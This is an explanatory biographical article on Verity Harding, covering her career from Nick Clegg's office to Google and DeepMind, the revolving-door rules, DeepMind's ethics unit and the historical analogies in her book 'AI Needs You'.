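# Verity Harding: from Nick Clegg's office to Google, DeepMind and the politics of AI

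## From the deputy prime minister's office to Google and DeepMind

Verity Harding is a British writer and adviser on the politics of technology. She worked for Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, while he was deputy prime minister in the coalition government of 2010 to 2015. In 2013 she joined Google, and in April 2016 she became the first global head of policy at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier. She now directs the AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) at the University of Cambridge and runs a consultancy, Formation Advisory. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) draws lessons for AI from the history of earlier technologies.

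Her move from a minister's office to Google drew criticism, which remains relevant because she has since written and advised on how governments should handle AI. Readers may want to know what she owes the companies she writes about.

### Adviser to Nick Clegg

Harding studied history at Oxford from 2003 to 2006 and then won a scholarship to Harvard's graduate school, according to Pembroke College, Oxford's *Why AI Needs You*. She came to government as a special adviser, a politically appointed temporary civil servant who advises a British minister. Unlike permanent officials, who must serve any government impartially, a special adviser may take the minister's political side. An adviser loses the job when the minister leaves office, according to the UK government's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026).

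A UK government return on gifts and hospitality for the last quarter of 2012 lists at least fourteen advisers in Clegg's office. Harding was one of thirteen who declared no hospitality. She covered home affairs and justice, including national security, human rights and digital privacy. PepTalk's *Verity Harding*, a speakers' agency profile, credits her with helping to enact the country's first equal marriage act. This is slightly imprecise, because the act became law in July 2013, two months after she left, so she must have worked on the bill's earlier stages.

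Of the subjects Harding worked on, surveillance mattered most to internet companies. The Communications Data Bill, which opponents nicknamed the "snooper's charter", would have let the authorities monitor individuals' web traffic. *Nick Clegg kills Snooper's Charter* (Reidy, 2013), written for the free-speech group Index on Censorship, reported that Clegg said on a radio phone-in on 25 April 2013 that the bill was "not going to happen" and called the idea neither workable nor proportionate. He left room for a narrower measure to help police match internet addresses to devices. It is unclear how much Harding influenced his position, but she advised him on these subjects, and within weeks she left for Google, whose users the bill would have affected.

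### The rules on leaving government

Critics call moves like hers, between government and the companies it regulates or buys from, the revolving door. Britain manages them through the Business Appointment Rules, which cover ministers, officials and special advisers for two years after they leave. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. ACOBA's *Fifteenth Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) gives two worries behind the rules for officials and advisers. A job might be a reward for past favours, or the new employer might gain an improper advantage from someone who knows about its competitors or about coming government policy. Applicants had to declare their dealings with the prospective employer over the previous two years. Their department added its view, the committee recommended terms, and the department's permanent secretary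 (its top official) decided special advisers' cases.

Harding left government in May 2013, received approval in June and started at Google in July. The committee noted that in her last two years of service she had no official or contractual dealings with Google and no access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Its conditions were that she not draw on privileged information from her time as a special adviser, and that she not lobby ministers, officials or special advisers on Google's behalf for one year from her last day.

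Harding's one-year ban was lenient by the standards of the time. Joanne Foster, who left the same office that October for a public relations firm, got a two-year lobbying ban. ACOBA's *Addendum of recommendations on appointments taken up by former Crown servants* records the same ban for Neil Sherlock, another Clegg adviser, who joined the accountancy firm PwC. The committee gave no reason for treating Harding differently. Seniority might explain the difference, though Joel Kenrick, an energy adviser who became a junior consultant at Boston Consulting Group, also got two years.

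Harding's entry also lacks the kind of finding included for Foster and Sherlock. The committee noted that Foster had not worked on any policy that could affect her new employer, and that Sherlock had had no influence on decisions affecting his. An omission from a two-paragraph summary proves little, but such a finding would have been odd for someone who had advised on digital privacy in the office that stopped the Communications Data Bill.

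The conditions also had limits. The Rules defined lobbying as communicating with government to influence a decision or policy. Harding was therefore free from her first day to explain to Google colleagues how ministers reach decisions, or which arguments carry weight in the Cabinet Office, as long as she left out privileged information. The committee had no power to police compliance with its advice and relied on publishing it. In 2013-14 it approved no application unconditionally and advised that none was unsuitable. The second figure makes the system look better than it was, because applicants sometimes withdrew after a warning and the committee published its advice only for jobs that people had taken up.

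The successor body, the Civil Service Commission, still uses publicity as a main tool. In June 2026 it recorded a breach over work that an applicant had taken on through a consultancy. It accepted the explanation that this was an accidental oversight and cited its policy of making breaches public (Civil Service Commission, 2026).

The terms have grown stricter, at least for senior people. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff who joined the AI company Anthropic in an external affairs role, sets six conditions. Besides the usual bar on using privileged information, he is banned for two years from lobbying the British government, advising on government bids and contracts, advising on any policy in which he had a specific part, and lobbying contacts he made in other governments and organisations to win business. He also may not engage with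 the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years, although the government may approach him. The comparison with Harding is rough, because a chief of staff is more senior than one adviser among fourteen. But her conditions did not ban her from advising on her former policy areas, and that ban would probably have mattered most for a surveillance adviser on her way to Google.

### Security policy at Google

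Sources differ on her first job at Google. The official approval notice from ACOBA (2013) gives it as "Public Policy Manager, Google UK", and CBS News still called her a public policy manager in January 2015, in *YouTube too overloaded to filter terrorist videos*. Later biographies call her Head of Security Policy for Google in Europe, and PepTalk's seems to say she led that work from 2013. She may have gained that title later, or the biographies may have merged two jobs. The records from the time are the better guide to her first role.

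At Google, Harding worked on online extremism and encryption, according to the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*. PepTalk adds the campaigns of Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition of technology companies, on how police in Britain and the United States obtain each other's data. She had covered the same field for Clegg, advising on how far the state should reach into private communications, and now she spoke for a company that held them. She may not have had to change her mind much, since the Liberal Democrats and the internet companies leaned the same way on web monitoring. Her earlier work on equal marriage had no obvious equivalent in the new job.

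Her best-documented appearance for Google came in January 2015, before the liberal group in the European Parliament, where Clegg's own party sat. Members wanted to know why YouTube, which Google owns, did not stop terrorist videos before they appeared. Harding told them that users uploaded about 300 hours of video every minute and that checking it all in advance would be "like screening a phone call before it's made", as The Irish Times reported in *YouTube unable to eliminate all terror content due to volume*. YouTube relied instead on users to flag videos, which staff then reviewed around the clock. A human always made the decision, she said, because a computer could not. (By 2017 YouTube was using machine learning to find extremist videos.)

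The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, Gilles de Kerchove, spoke at the same session and gave figures that were awkward for her case. When a Scotland Yard unit reported material that broke Google's guidelines, the company removed 93% of it, compared with about a third of the material individuals reported. Ordinary users may flag many videos that break no rule, or Google may have taken police reports more seriously. De Kerchove wanted specialist units in every member state to do the reporting, and he thought legislation would be "an awfully monumental exercise".

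None of this breached her conditions. The one-year ban had ended in May 2014 and had never applied to the European Parliament.

### The charge of bought influence

Harding had been at DeepMind for about two months when a study of Google's hiring named her. *Google's European Revolving Door*, published by the Google Transparency Project in June 2016, counted at least 80 moves between Google and European governments over roughly a decade. Google had hired at least 65 officials since 2005, at least 26 of them British, and 15 people had moved from Google into government. The project presented the hiring as an attempt to gain influence against antitrust action and privacy regulation. It inferred this motive partly from timing, since 18 of the moves came in 2011, more than double the year before and just after the European Commission had opened its first antitrust investigation of Google. It also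 quoted the Labour MP Margaret Hodge, who had "absolutely no doubt" that such hires were part of Google's strategy.

The researchers took their names from news articles and LinkedIn pages, as Sobliye (2017) explained in *Investigating Google's revolving door*, a follow-up that reused the data. This method misses people who do not publicize their careers, so every total is given as "at least". The examples also vary widely. They include a former Downing Street adviser who became an events manager at Google and a Conservative Party man who ran the company's travel business before entering parliament. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, counts as a government appointee because he sat on David Cameron's business advisory council. The project did not compare Google with other large companies, so a reader cannot tell whether 65 hires in a decade is many. Sobliye also guessed at a different explanation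 for 2011, at least in Britain, where people may have changed jobs after the 2010 general election, but she did not have time to test it.

*Google Hiring EU Government Officials to Gain Influence, Project Claims*, an article in Inverse, pointed out that the project belonged to the Campaign for Accountability, a Washington non-profit that would not name its donors. Two months later, an executive at Oracle, a software company then fighting Google in court, confirmed to Roberts (2016), in *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group*, that Oracle was one of many contributors. Microsoft denied being another. Google later complained about the group's funding in *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, its reply to a different report. Funding from a rival is a good reason to distrust the project's choice of target and its framing, but it does not make the job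 moves untrue, and official records confirm Harding's.

The study contained little about Harding herself beyond her old job and her new one. It then mentioned that DeepMind had obtained the health records of 1.6 million NHS patients without their knowledge or consent. Putting these facts together suggests a connection, but DeepMind signed the agreement for the records in 2015, before she joined. A closer conflict came up in September 2016, when ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2016) dealt with Will Cavendish, who wanted to join DeepMind. He was a former director general at the Department of Health and had been responsible for policy on data sharing.

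Google's hiring of Harding invites two possible charges, that the job rewarded a favour or that it bought access to government. The only candidate for the favour is Clegg's veto of the Communications Data Bill, a veto that civil-liberties campaigners had wanted for their own reasons. Access was at least possible, since she could lawfully have lobbied her old colleagues from May 2014, when her ban ended, until Clegg left office a year later. Whittam Smith (2016), in *Google's dangerously close relationship with our decision-making politicians needs to be challenged*, put Google's meetings with ministers at 24 between January 2014 and March 2015, but nothing public ties Harding to any of them. Google has also never depended on her for access. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* put its meetings with ministers and senior officials at 46 in the second half of 2024 alone.

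Successive British governments have accepted the principle, stated in ACOBA's report, that the public interest is served when people with experience of public administration can go into business. A company that must answer a parliament's questions about terrorist videos does better, and perhaps behaves better, with someone who knows what legislators worry about. But the same knowledge also makes a former adviser worth hiring for a company that wants to weaken a law. In Harding's case, there is evidence that Google acquired this knowledge, but none that it changed a decision. That lack of evidence is only limited reassurance, because advice given inside a company leaves no public trace.

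### DeepMind, Cambridge and Formation Advisory

At DeepMind, Harding built the policy team and in 2017 helped to found the company's ethics unit. She also co-founded the Partnership on AI and later became its treasurer. DeepMind, Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft launched the partnership in 2016, though it also includes academics and charities, and her biographies describe it as independent. In 2018 and 2019 she belonged to the expert network at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that developed the first intergovernmental principles on AI, which the G20 then took up. The head of policy at a leading laboratory therefore helped to develop principles meant to guide governments in dealing with laboratories. International bodies routinely invite industry to join such groups, and the principles are not binding.

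The date she left is less certain. WIRED dates her time at DeepMind from 2016 to 2020. *Verity Harding*, from Jesus College, Cambridge, describes her as on secondment from DeepMind while researching historical approaches to governing new technologies. The University of Cambridge refers to "a decade at Alphabet", Google's parent company, which would run to about 2023 if taken literally. She most likely gave up the policy post around 2020 and stayed an employee for some time after. The secondment matters because her research at Cambridge was on the subject of her later book, and she would have had a job at DeepMind to return to while doing it.

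Since 2022 she has had her own business, Formation Advisory. Her *Biography* says it advises "the world's leading companies and public leaders" on AI strategy but names no clients. She also takes paid speaking work through agencies. By early 2024 she was partly back in government, serving on the Cabinet Office's Digital Advisory Board, a group of outside experts.

Harding's current interests are less visible than her earlier ones. In 2013 anyone could look up which company she was joining and on what terms. A client of Formation Advisory could be an AI developer with a direct stake in the policies she writes about, or a retailer with none. British law does not require her to disclose who her clients are, because the statutory register of consultant lobbyists covers people who contact ministers or permanent secretaries for paying clients and does not cover advice on strategy.

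## An ethics unit inside an AI company

Harding helped to found DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit that researched the social effects of AI. It opened on 3 October 2017 with Harding and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, as co-leads. Temperton (2017) reported in the WIRED UK article *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* that the unit had about eight staff and planned to have 25 within a year. They would study questions such as how to hold an algorithm to account, pay outside researchers to do the same, and organise public debates. The published design gave them no authority over what DeepMind built or sold.

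The unit's researchers would work in parallel with the people building DeepMind's products, according to The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017). Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* found no indication that the researchers would examine the company's own work. An internal review board, by contrast, looks at projects before they go ahead and can stop them.

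Google had reportedly promised a separate ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. The promise became known through unnamed sources, and DeepMind would not say who sat on the board or confirm that it had met, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Temperton that the board had some outside members and had been "reasonably successful". He said it dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away. The new unit had no power, but it worked publicly on present problems, whereas the board met in secret and outsiders could not check its powers.

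The unit is harder to distinguish from a lobbying team. Lobbyists try to change laws in their employer's favour, whereas the unit was meant to produce research that others could test. But AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* noted that both leaders came from policy jobs. Harding also seems to have remained global head of policy while co-leading the unit, so an official who met her in 2018 could reasonably have been unsure which of the two roles she was there in.

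### The launch post

Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that the unit had two aims, giving technologists practical help with ethics and enabling society to foresee and steer what AI does to it. They also wrote that history gives no guarantee that new technology brings social progress, an idea Harding later developed into a book.

Legassick and Harding wrote that "technology is not value neutral", rejecting the familiar defence that a tool is neither good nor bad and only its users can do wrong. Their post cited Julia Angwin's study of software that American courts used to predict reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, the software wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white ones. Science Trends explained that a program can do this without any data on race, because details such as the quality of someone's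 housing act as a stand-in for it. Whoever picks the data therefore makes a moral choice, perhaps without noticing. They concluded that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work.

They also started from the premise that "all AI applications should remain under meaningful human control". They did not define the phrase, and said it would take research to work out what it means in practice. This was honest, but it left DeepMind with a commitment that covered every product and that nobody was explicitly assigned to enforce.

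Six unpaid outside fellows advised the unit. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe); the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Diane Coyle; the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres; and James Manyika, who chaired the consultancy McKinsey's research institute. Their remit was to "help provide oversight, critical feedback and guidance", as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, quoted it that October in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*. Their oversight covered the unit's research programme but not DeepMind's products. None had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Coyle told Temperton that she could say what she liked.

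The unit also adopted five principles. Its work should bring social benefit, rest on rigorous evidence, be transparent and open, draw on diverse disciplines, and include the public. Science Trends reported that in practice this meant peer review, grants without conditions, no attempt to influence results, and disclosure of funding, although DeepMind would sometimes reveal only that it had funded a project and not how much it had paid. Temperton listed six areas of research: privacy and fair treatment, the effects of AI on the economy, who is accountable for what AI systems do, how to contain their risks, which values they should follow, and how they might help with global problems.

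### The records of 1.6 million patients

The NHS records that the Google Transparency Project had cited against DeepMind came from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The trust shared them under the 2015 agreement so that it and DeepMind could develop Streams, an app that helps doctors detect acute kidney injury. In 2017, months before the unit's launch, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the deal broke the law. The finding was against the trust, although some press reports suggested that DeepMind had lost the case. A DeepMind spokesperson quoted by Temperton admitted that the company had underestimated how complicated the NHS and its data rules were.

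TechCentral.ie expected the launch of an ethics unit to help repair DeepMind's image. The timing only partly supports the idea that the unit was created for this purpose. Temperton reported that it had been in development for 18 months, so work began in about April 2016, the month Harding joined and well before the ruling. But New Scientist had exposed the deal that same year, so the plan may still have been a response to the row.

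Such a unit might not have prevented the deal even if it had existed in 2015, although SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) suggested that an in-house team could help steer the company away from misusing its technology. A data protection lawyer reading the agreement might have caught the fault, but the unit had no stated right to see agreements or delay them. It could have commissioned research into what patients expect, but such research takes a year or more, and the deal would probably have gone ahead before it was finished.

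Good advice was already available. In 2015 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had published a report on health data that stressed transparency and public participation, both of which the Royal Free deal lacked. Suleyman wanted anthropologists, sociologists and specialists on bias inside the company because they could give engineers feedback "you can't get from encouraging someone to read a paper". The NHS case partly supports his view, since published advice did not help. An ethicist on the Streams team might have done better, but only if managers listened. The unit's researchers, however, were supposed to work alongside product teams rather than in them.

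In 2016 DeepMind set up a panel of nine independent reviewers for its NHS work, which published its first annual report the next year. The panel came too late for the original agreement, but unlike the ethics unit, it had a defined product to inspect and a duty to report on it in public. The ruling did not slow the business much. DeepMind agreed partnerships with two more NHS trusts in 2017, bringing the total to four, according to its review of the year, *2017* (2017).

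### What the unit paid for and published

Of the unit's two aims, the outward one is better documented. Within weeks of the launch, DeepMind and its partners held a session on algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons with Human Rights Watch, members of the British armed forces and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. *We want AI to benefit the world*, DeepMind's own account of its ethics work, also lists public discussions with the Royal Society and unrestricted grants to several universities.

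The best-documented project is a citizens' jury run by the RSA, a British charity. In 2018 it brought together 25 to 29 people over four days and asked them under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, published in October 2019, reported their answers. They wanted a legal requirement to explain decisions, a right of appeal, and audits, which had to be independent and external to be credible. They broadly supported AI in the NHS but worried that data collected to train a system might be used for other purposes, such as insurance claims.

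DeepMind commissioned and paid for the jury but, according to the RSA, had no part in designing or running it. The jurors set a standard for audits that no unit inside DeepMind could have met, which suggests that the promise not to influence research was kept in this case. The public record does not show whether DeepMind changed anything in response.

The university grants raise more doubt. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, used freedom of information requests to show that Oxford had received at least £17 million from Google over five years, much of it for technical research. DeepMind separately funded a project at the Oxford Internet Institute on explainable and accountable algorithms, which began in January 2018. Williams found two papers on algorithmic accountability by researchers on the project that did not acknowledge DeepMind's money. Four papers from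 the institute did acknowledge funding from Google or DeepMind, all written or published in April 2019 or later. The institute said outside funding does not compromise its research and that the two researchers had recently criticised the industry and called for stricter rules. It would not say how much its Google grants were worth.

Judging by this evidence, nobody paid for a particular conclusion. The recipients were responsible for the lapse in disclosure, though it broke a rule the unit had set for its own collaborations. Lina Dencik of Cardiff University had a broader objection. She told Williams that corporate grants create dependency when academics are under such pressure to find outside money. Removing conditions from a grant does not resolve this objection, because the recipient may still want another one.

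It is harder to establish what the unit's own staff published in its first two years. In slides on responsible AI, Google DeepMind (2024) later presented research that included a 2021 paper on the risks of harm from language models and a 2024 paper on the ethics of advanced AI assistants. Both concern products that Google makes, so the company's later ethics researchers did study its own business. Quartz had seen no sign of such work in 2017.

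### From ethics unit to later teams

It is unclear when the unit ended, or whether it ever reached 25 staff. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), a directory entry, lists it as "put to rest" and links to a web page archived in August 2019. The name survived for some time in job titles. An undated advertisement, DeepMind's *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, sought someone to analyse the benefits and risks of life-science projects and advise the teams doing them. That role is closer to the inward half of the unit's dual aim than anything on record from 2017.

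By 2024 the company had an internal council for responsibility and safety and another, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, for extreme risks from artificial general intelligence. Policy staff took on some of the public engagement. Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI* describes nine roundtables they held with civil society organisations in 2023. Manyika, the former fellow, became a Google executive and co-wrote, with two others, the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes interdisciplinary writing on general intelligence.

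The nearest present-day counterpart to the unit is the AI Responsibility team, about 90 people who test Google's models for risks such as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and who study the psychological effects of chatbots. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported a wider restructuring. Weeks later, in August 2026, reports emerged that Google was moving the team out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), written for a Russian technology site, reported the reply of Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who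 leads the team, that it would keep its work, staff numbers and access to DeepMind. She may be right, but a team that reports to lobbyists has a harder time showing that it does not soften its findings. Harding's two jobs had raised a milder version of the same problem.

### Respectability or influence

Critics of company ethics units argue that they make a firm look respectable without limiting what it does. Within days of the launch, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics politely raised this concern, saying that the unit would be a useful source of knowledge but, as part of Google, could not have the independence that public confidence needs. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) includes objections from Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, who asked how a company could fund impartial research into a technology it hoped to profit from.

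Defenders replied that an ideal public unit was rarely the alternative to a company one. Coyle said that this kind of work is hard to start in universities, which reward people for staying in one discipline, and that she thought DeepMind was sincere. Bostrom agreed that a single voice on AI ethics would be worrying, but said there were many. Both were fellows of the unit, though unpaid and free to criticise it. That freedom was most useful on matters they could see. Coyle described her role as reviewing research, joining workshops and giving feedback, which would not necessarily have shown her contracts or unreleased products.

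Most of the evidence that the unit influenced DeepMind comes from the company. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) credited DeepMind's principles with shaping how it released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins. DeepMind also signed pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, one of the subjects the unit had taken up. Neither example can be traced to the unit, and there is no public case of its staff stopping or delaying a product. This is weak evidence that they had no influence, since advisers who privately talk a manager out of a bad idea leave no public record.

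A dispute in 2026 gives some idea of what internal objection can achieve when a company has more at stake. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a campaign against Google's AI deal with the Pentagon. Its author, Alex Turner, then a researcher at DeepMind, raised the matter with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and proposed a framework for such work. By his account, nobody evaluated it, and Google signed the deal. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google had decided not to renew an earlier Pentagon AI contract. Turner gives only his side of the dispute, and a single deal made under heavy government pressure may not be typical. Still, he had expertise and access to senior people, which is about all that DeepMind Ethics & Society could have brought to a similar argument.

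## What "AI Needs You" argues from history

In *AI Needs You*, Harding argues that citizens and their governments, rather than AI companies, should choose what AI is for, and that the history of earlier technologies shows they can. "AI is too important just to be left to the AI community alone," she told TIME magazine, in a remark that Pembroke College, Oxford, repeated when the book came out.

Harding began the project while she was at DeepMind. In 2019 she and Diane Coyle, an economist and fellow of DeepMind's ethics unit, held a workshop to test whether the AI industry could learn from earlier experiments in public policy. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) announced a year of research at Cambridge on four cases: the Outer Space Treaty, Britain's rules on embryo research, the body that runs internet domain names, and the European ban on genetically modified crops. The finished book,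 *AI Needs You* (Harding, 2024), has chapters on space, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and the internet before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but none on the crops.

### The argument

A historical analogy is an argument that what worked or failed with an earlier technology is a guide to a new one. Harding's has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technologies carry the values of the people and societies that make them.
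2. Past societies steered powerful technologies towards the public good.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter for steering.
4. Democratic societies can therefore steer AI too.

Harding supports the first premise in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* by arguing that politics and culture decide whose work gets funded and how society receives and regulates the result. She and Sean Legassick had said much the same when they launched the ethics unit. Few people would deny this, but it shows only that different choices would produce different AI, not that the public can make those choices.

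The second premise rests on the historical cases, and most of the dispute is about the third. Harding wrote in 2020 that nobody can simply apply the lessons of the past to the present, and she says she is more interested in the politics of the space race than in its satellites. This seems the right way to use an analogy, because AI has to share whatever made rockets and embryos governable but need not resemble them in other ways.

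### Outer space

States signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the moon. Under the treaty, exploring space is "the province of all mankind" and no country may claim territory there. It also bans nuclear weapons from orbit, the moon and the planets, and that ban has held so far, as Ruth Aylett noted in her review for the Morning Star. Harding gives much of the credit to Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, who she says balanced national defence against international cooperation.

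She concludes from the treaty that determined leaders can reach agreement even with a dangerous rival, and that a modest agreement made early is better than a complete one made late. She wrote in 2020 that the treaty's limited nature "was a feature and not a flaw", because it gave the world a basic framework before anyone had walked on the moon. The book applies this to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. She argues that if the superpowers could keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, states today could agree to limit autonomous weapons.

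Aylett doubts that the comparison holds, because only two fairly stable powers could reach space in the 1960s. Both sides also probably gave up little by keeping warheads out of orbit, since each could already hit the other with missiles launched from the ground. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are already useful to armies. The treaty is therefore better evidence that rivals can agree to give up what they do not yet need.

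Harding concedes that the drafters did not foresee private companies such as SpaceX and that the treaty does not account for them. This concedes slightly too much, because Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. The Federation of American Scientists' *ASTRA*, a proposal for new American space law, still treats the treaty as the source of core duties for any country with a space programme. A similar rule for AI, making governments answerable to each other for the laboratories on their territory, might be easier to agree on than a ban on a weapon.

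### The Warnock inquiry

Harding sees the closest parallel to AI in the debates over biotechnology in the 1970s and 1980s, when people worried about corporate influence, an unknown future and what it means to be human. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978. Her birth gave hope to infertile couples, but it also caused "some disquiet about where this new technology might lead", as a junior health minister later told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1984). IVF had made it possible to keep a human embryo alive outside the body, and scientists wanted to experiment on them.

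In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry. Its chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher and former headmistress, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with fertility and genetics. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, a social worker, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren. Warnock later told BioNews, the trust's news service, that opponents of embryo research would not have trusted a committee led by a doctor or a scientist, because they thought such people had no regard for morality. A philosopher had no expertise of her own to defend and was used to working out what other people meant.

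The committee spent a year taking evidence. It heard from about 300 expert individuals and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. It never published this evidence or explained how it had affected the recommendations. This matters for Harding's argument because the committee consulted the public widely but chose the 14-day limit itself.

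The people it heard from held views that no compromise could fully reconcile. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes the range. Some believed an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, so destroying it for research is wrong whatever the benefit. Others saw a collection of cells that needed no special protection. In between were people who thought an embryo gains moral status gradually as it develops.

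The committee declined to settle when human life begins. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, it held that such questions look factual but mix facts with moral judgements. It asked instead up to what stage research on an embryo could be justified. McLaren's advice strongly influenced the scientific part of the answer, according to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. The committee recommended a limit of 14 days after fertilisation for keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory.

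Warnock thought the 14-day limit got through Parliament because the number was simple. "Everybody can count up to 14," she told BioNews, and she was sure that a description of a stage of development would have failed. The limit also gave most sides something they wanted. Scientists could do their research, and people with gradualist views got protection for the embryo from roughly the point where it becomes an individual. Those who regarded the research as murder lost on the main point, but they got a criminal penalty for exceeding the limit and a regulator to inspect the laboratories. There was still no strict consensus, and the report included three statements of dissent by members.

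It also helped that the limit barely restricted scientists. Keeping embryos alive was still so difficult that 14 days seemed more than enough, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*. It was not until 2016 that two teams, one American and one British, reported growing embryos for nearly that long, and both stopped before the limit, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* describes. Some scientists have since pressed for 28 days, but Warnock opposed any change.

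The committee reported in July 1984, according to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008), but Parliament did not legislate until 1990, and the outcome was in doubt in between. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by a large majority to give a second reading to a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill failed because its opponents used up the available time. Medical bodies ran a voluntary licensing scheme in the meantime. Waterloo Public Library's *Technological Past and Present* highlights from Harding's account that Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, also changed her position on the legislation. The 1990 act made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* records, and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license and inspect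 clinics and research.

In the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore, finds IVF a curious example, partly because reproductive rights now divide American politics deeply. But the American experience arguably supports Harding's case. A US government advisory board proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock, and Congress never made it law. Both countries had the technology and a proposed limit, but Britain also had a trusted inquiry, a parliamentary settlement and a regulator, and IVF largely stopped being a party-political issue there. Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, likewise calls the report a model for other ethically charged sciences.

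An equivalent line for AI would have to be something anybody could check. "Meaningful human control", the phrase from the launch of DeepMind's ethics unit that Harding used again in 2020, fails that test because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a system fits it. Like a stage of embryo development, it is a description.

Computing power is easier to count. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But models don't change in any particular way at that threshold, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, whereas embryos develop at the same pace now as they did in 1984. A ban on a particular use might come closer to the 14-day limit. For instance, a rule that no shop or school may use AI to identify people by their faces gives a yes or no answer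 in most cases. But companies already sell such systems, so this rule, unlike the 14-day limit, would have opponents with money to lose from the first day.

### The internet before and after 9/11

The first of Harding's two internet chapters covers the network's early growth and the politicians who encouraged it, including Al Gore. She admires the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the Clinton administration helped set up in 1998 to coordinate domain names and addresses. Engineers, companies, governments and campaigners ran it together, and it later became independent of the American government. Harding sees it as an example of how much people can achieve through unglamorous meetings, and she hopes for a similarly independent international body for AI.

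Aylett points out that ICANN regulates internet addresses, not what people do with the internet. ICANN also has power that an AI body would lack. A website missing from its shared directory is very hard to reach, so everyone has a reason to accept the directory's rules, whereas AI developers don't depend on a shared directory. And while ICANN was succeeding at its narrow job, the internet went from open ideals to commerce and surveillance, a change that Harding also discusses in BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*.

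Her last case is largely one of failure. After the 2001 attacks, democratic governments greatly expanded digital surveillance, and in 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed its extent. The revelations came after Harding left government and before she started at Google, she recalled in a podcast interview written up in *Who's responsible for AI?* (Marshall, 2024). People also came to realise how much data companies were collecting about them. Harding concludes that developers are now building AI in "an environment of shattered trust", and that governments should limit AI surveillance before it spreads further.

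This case is the most like AI of the four, since some of the same companies are involved and AI makes the same kinds of data more useful. It is also the most awkward for her conclusion, because democratic control protects the public only if people can find out what their government is doing. After 2001, elected governments steered the technology towards watching their own citizens, mostly in secret.

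### Is AI similar enough?

Chesterman mainly doubts the IVF comparison because fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, which makes the red lines beyond it easier to see and debate. AI has no single goal. Harding in effect answers that we should judge each use separately. She is comfortable with AI that recommends a television programme and much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer. This approach is sensible for finished products but harder to apply to a general model sold for thousands of uses.

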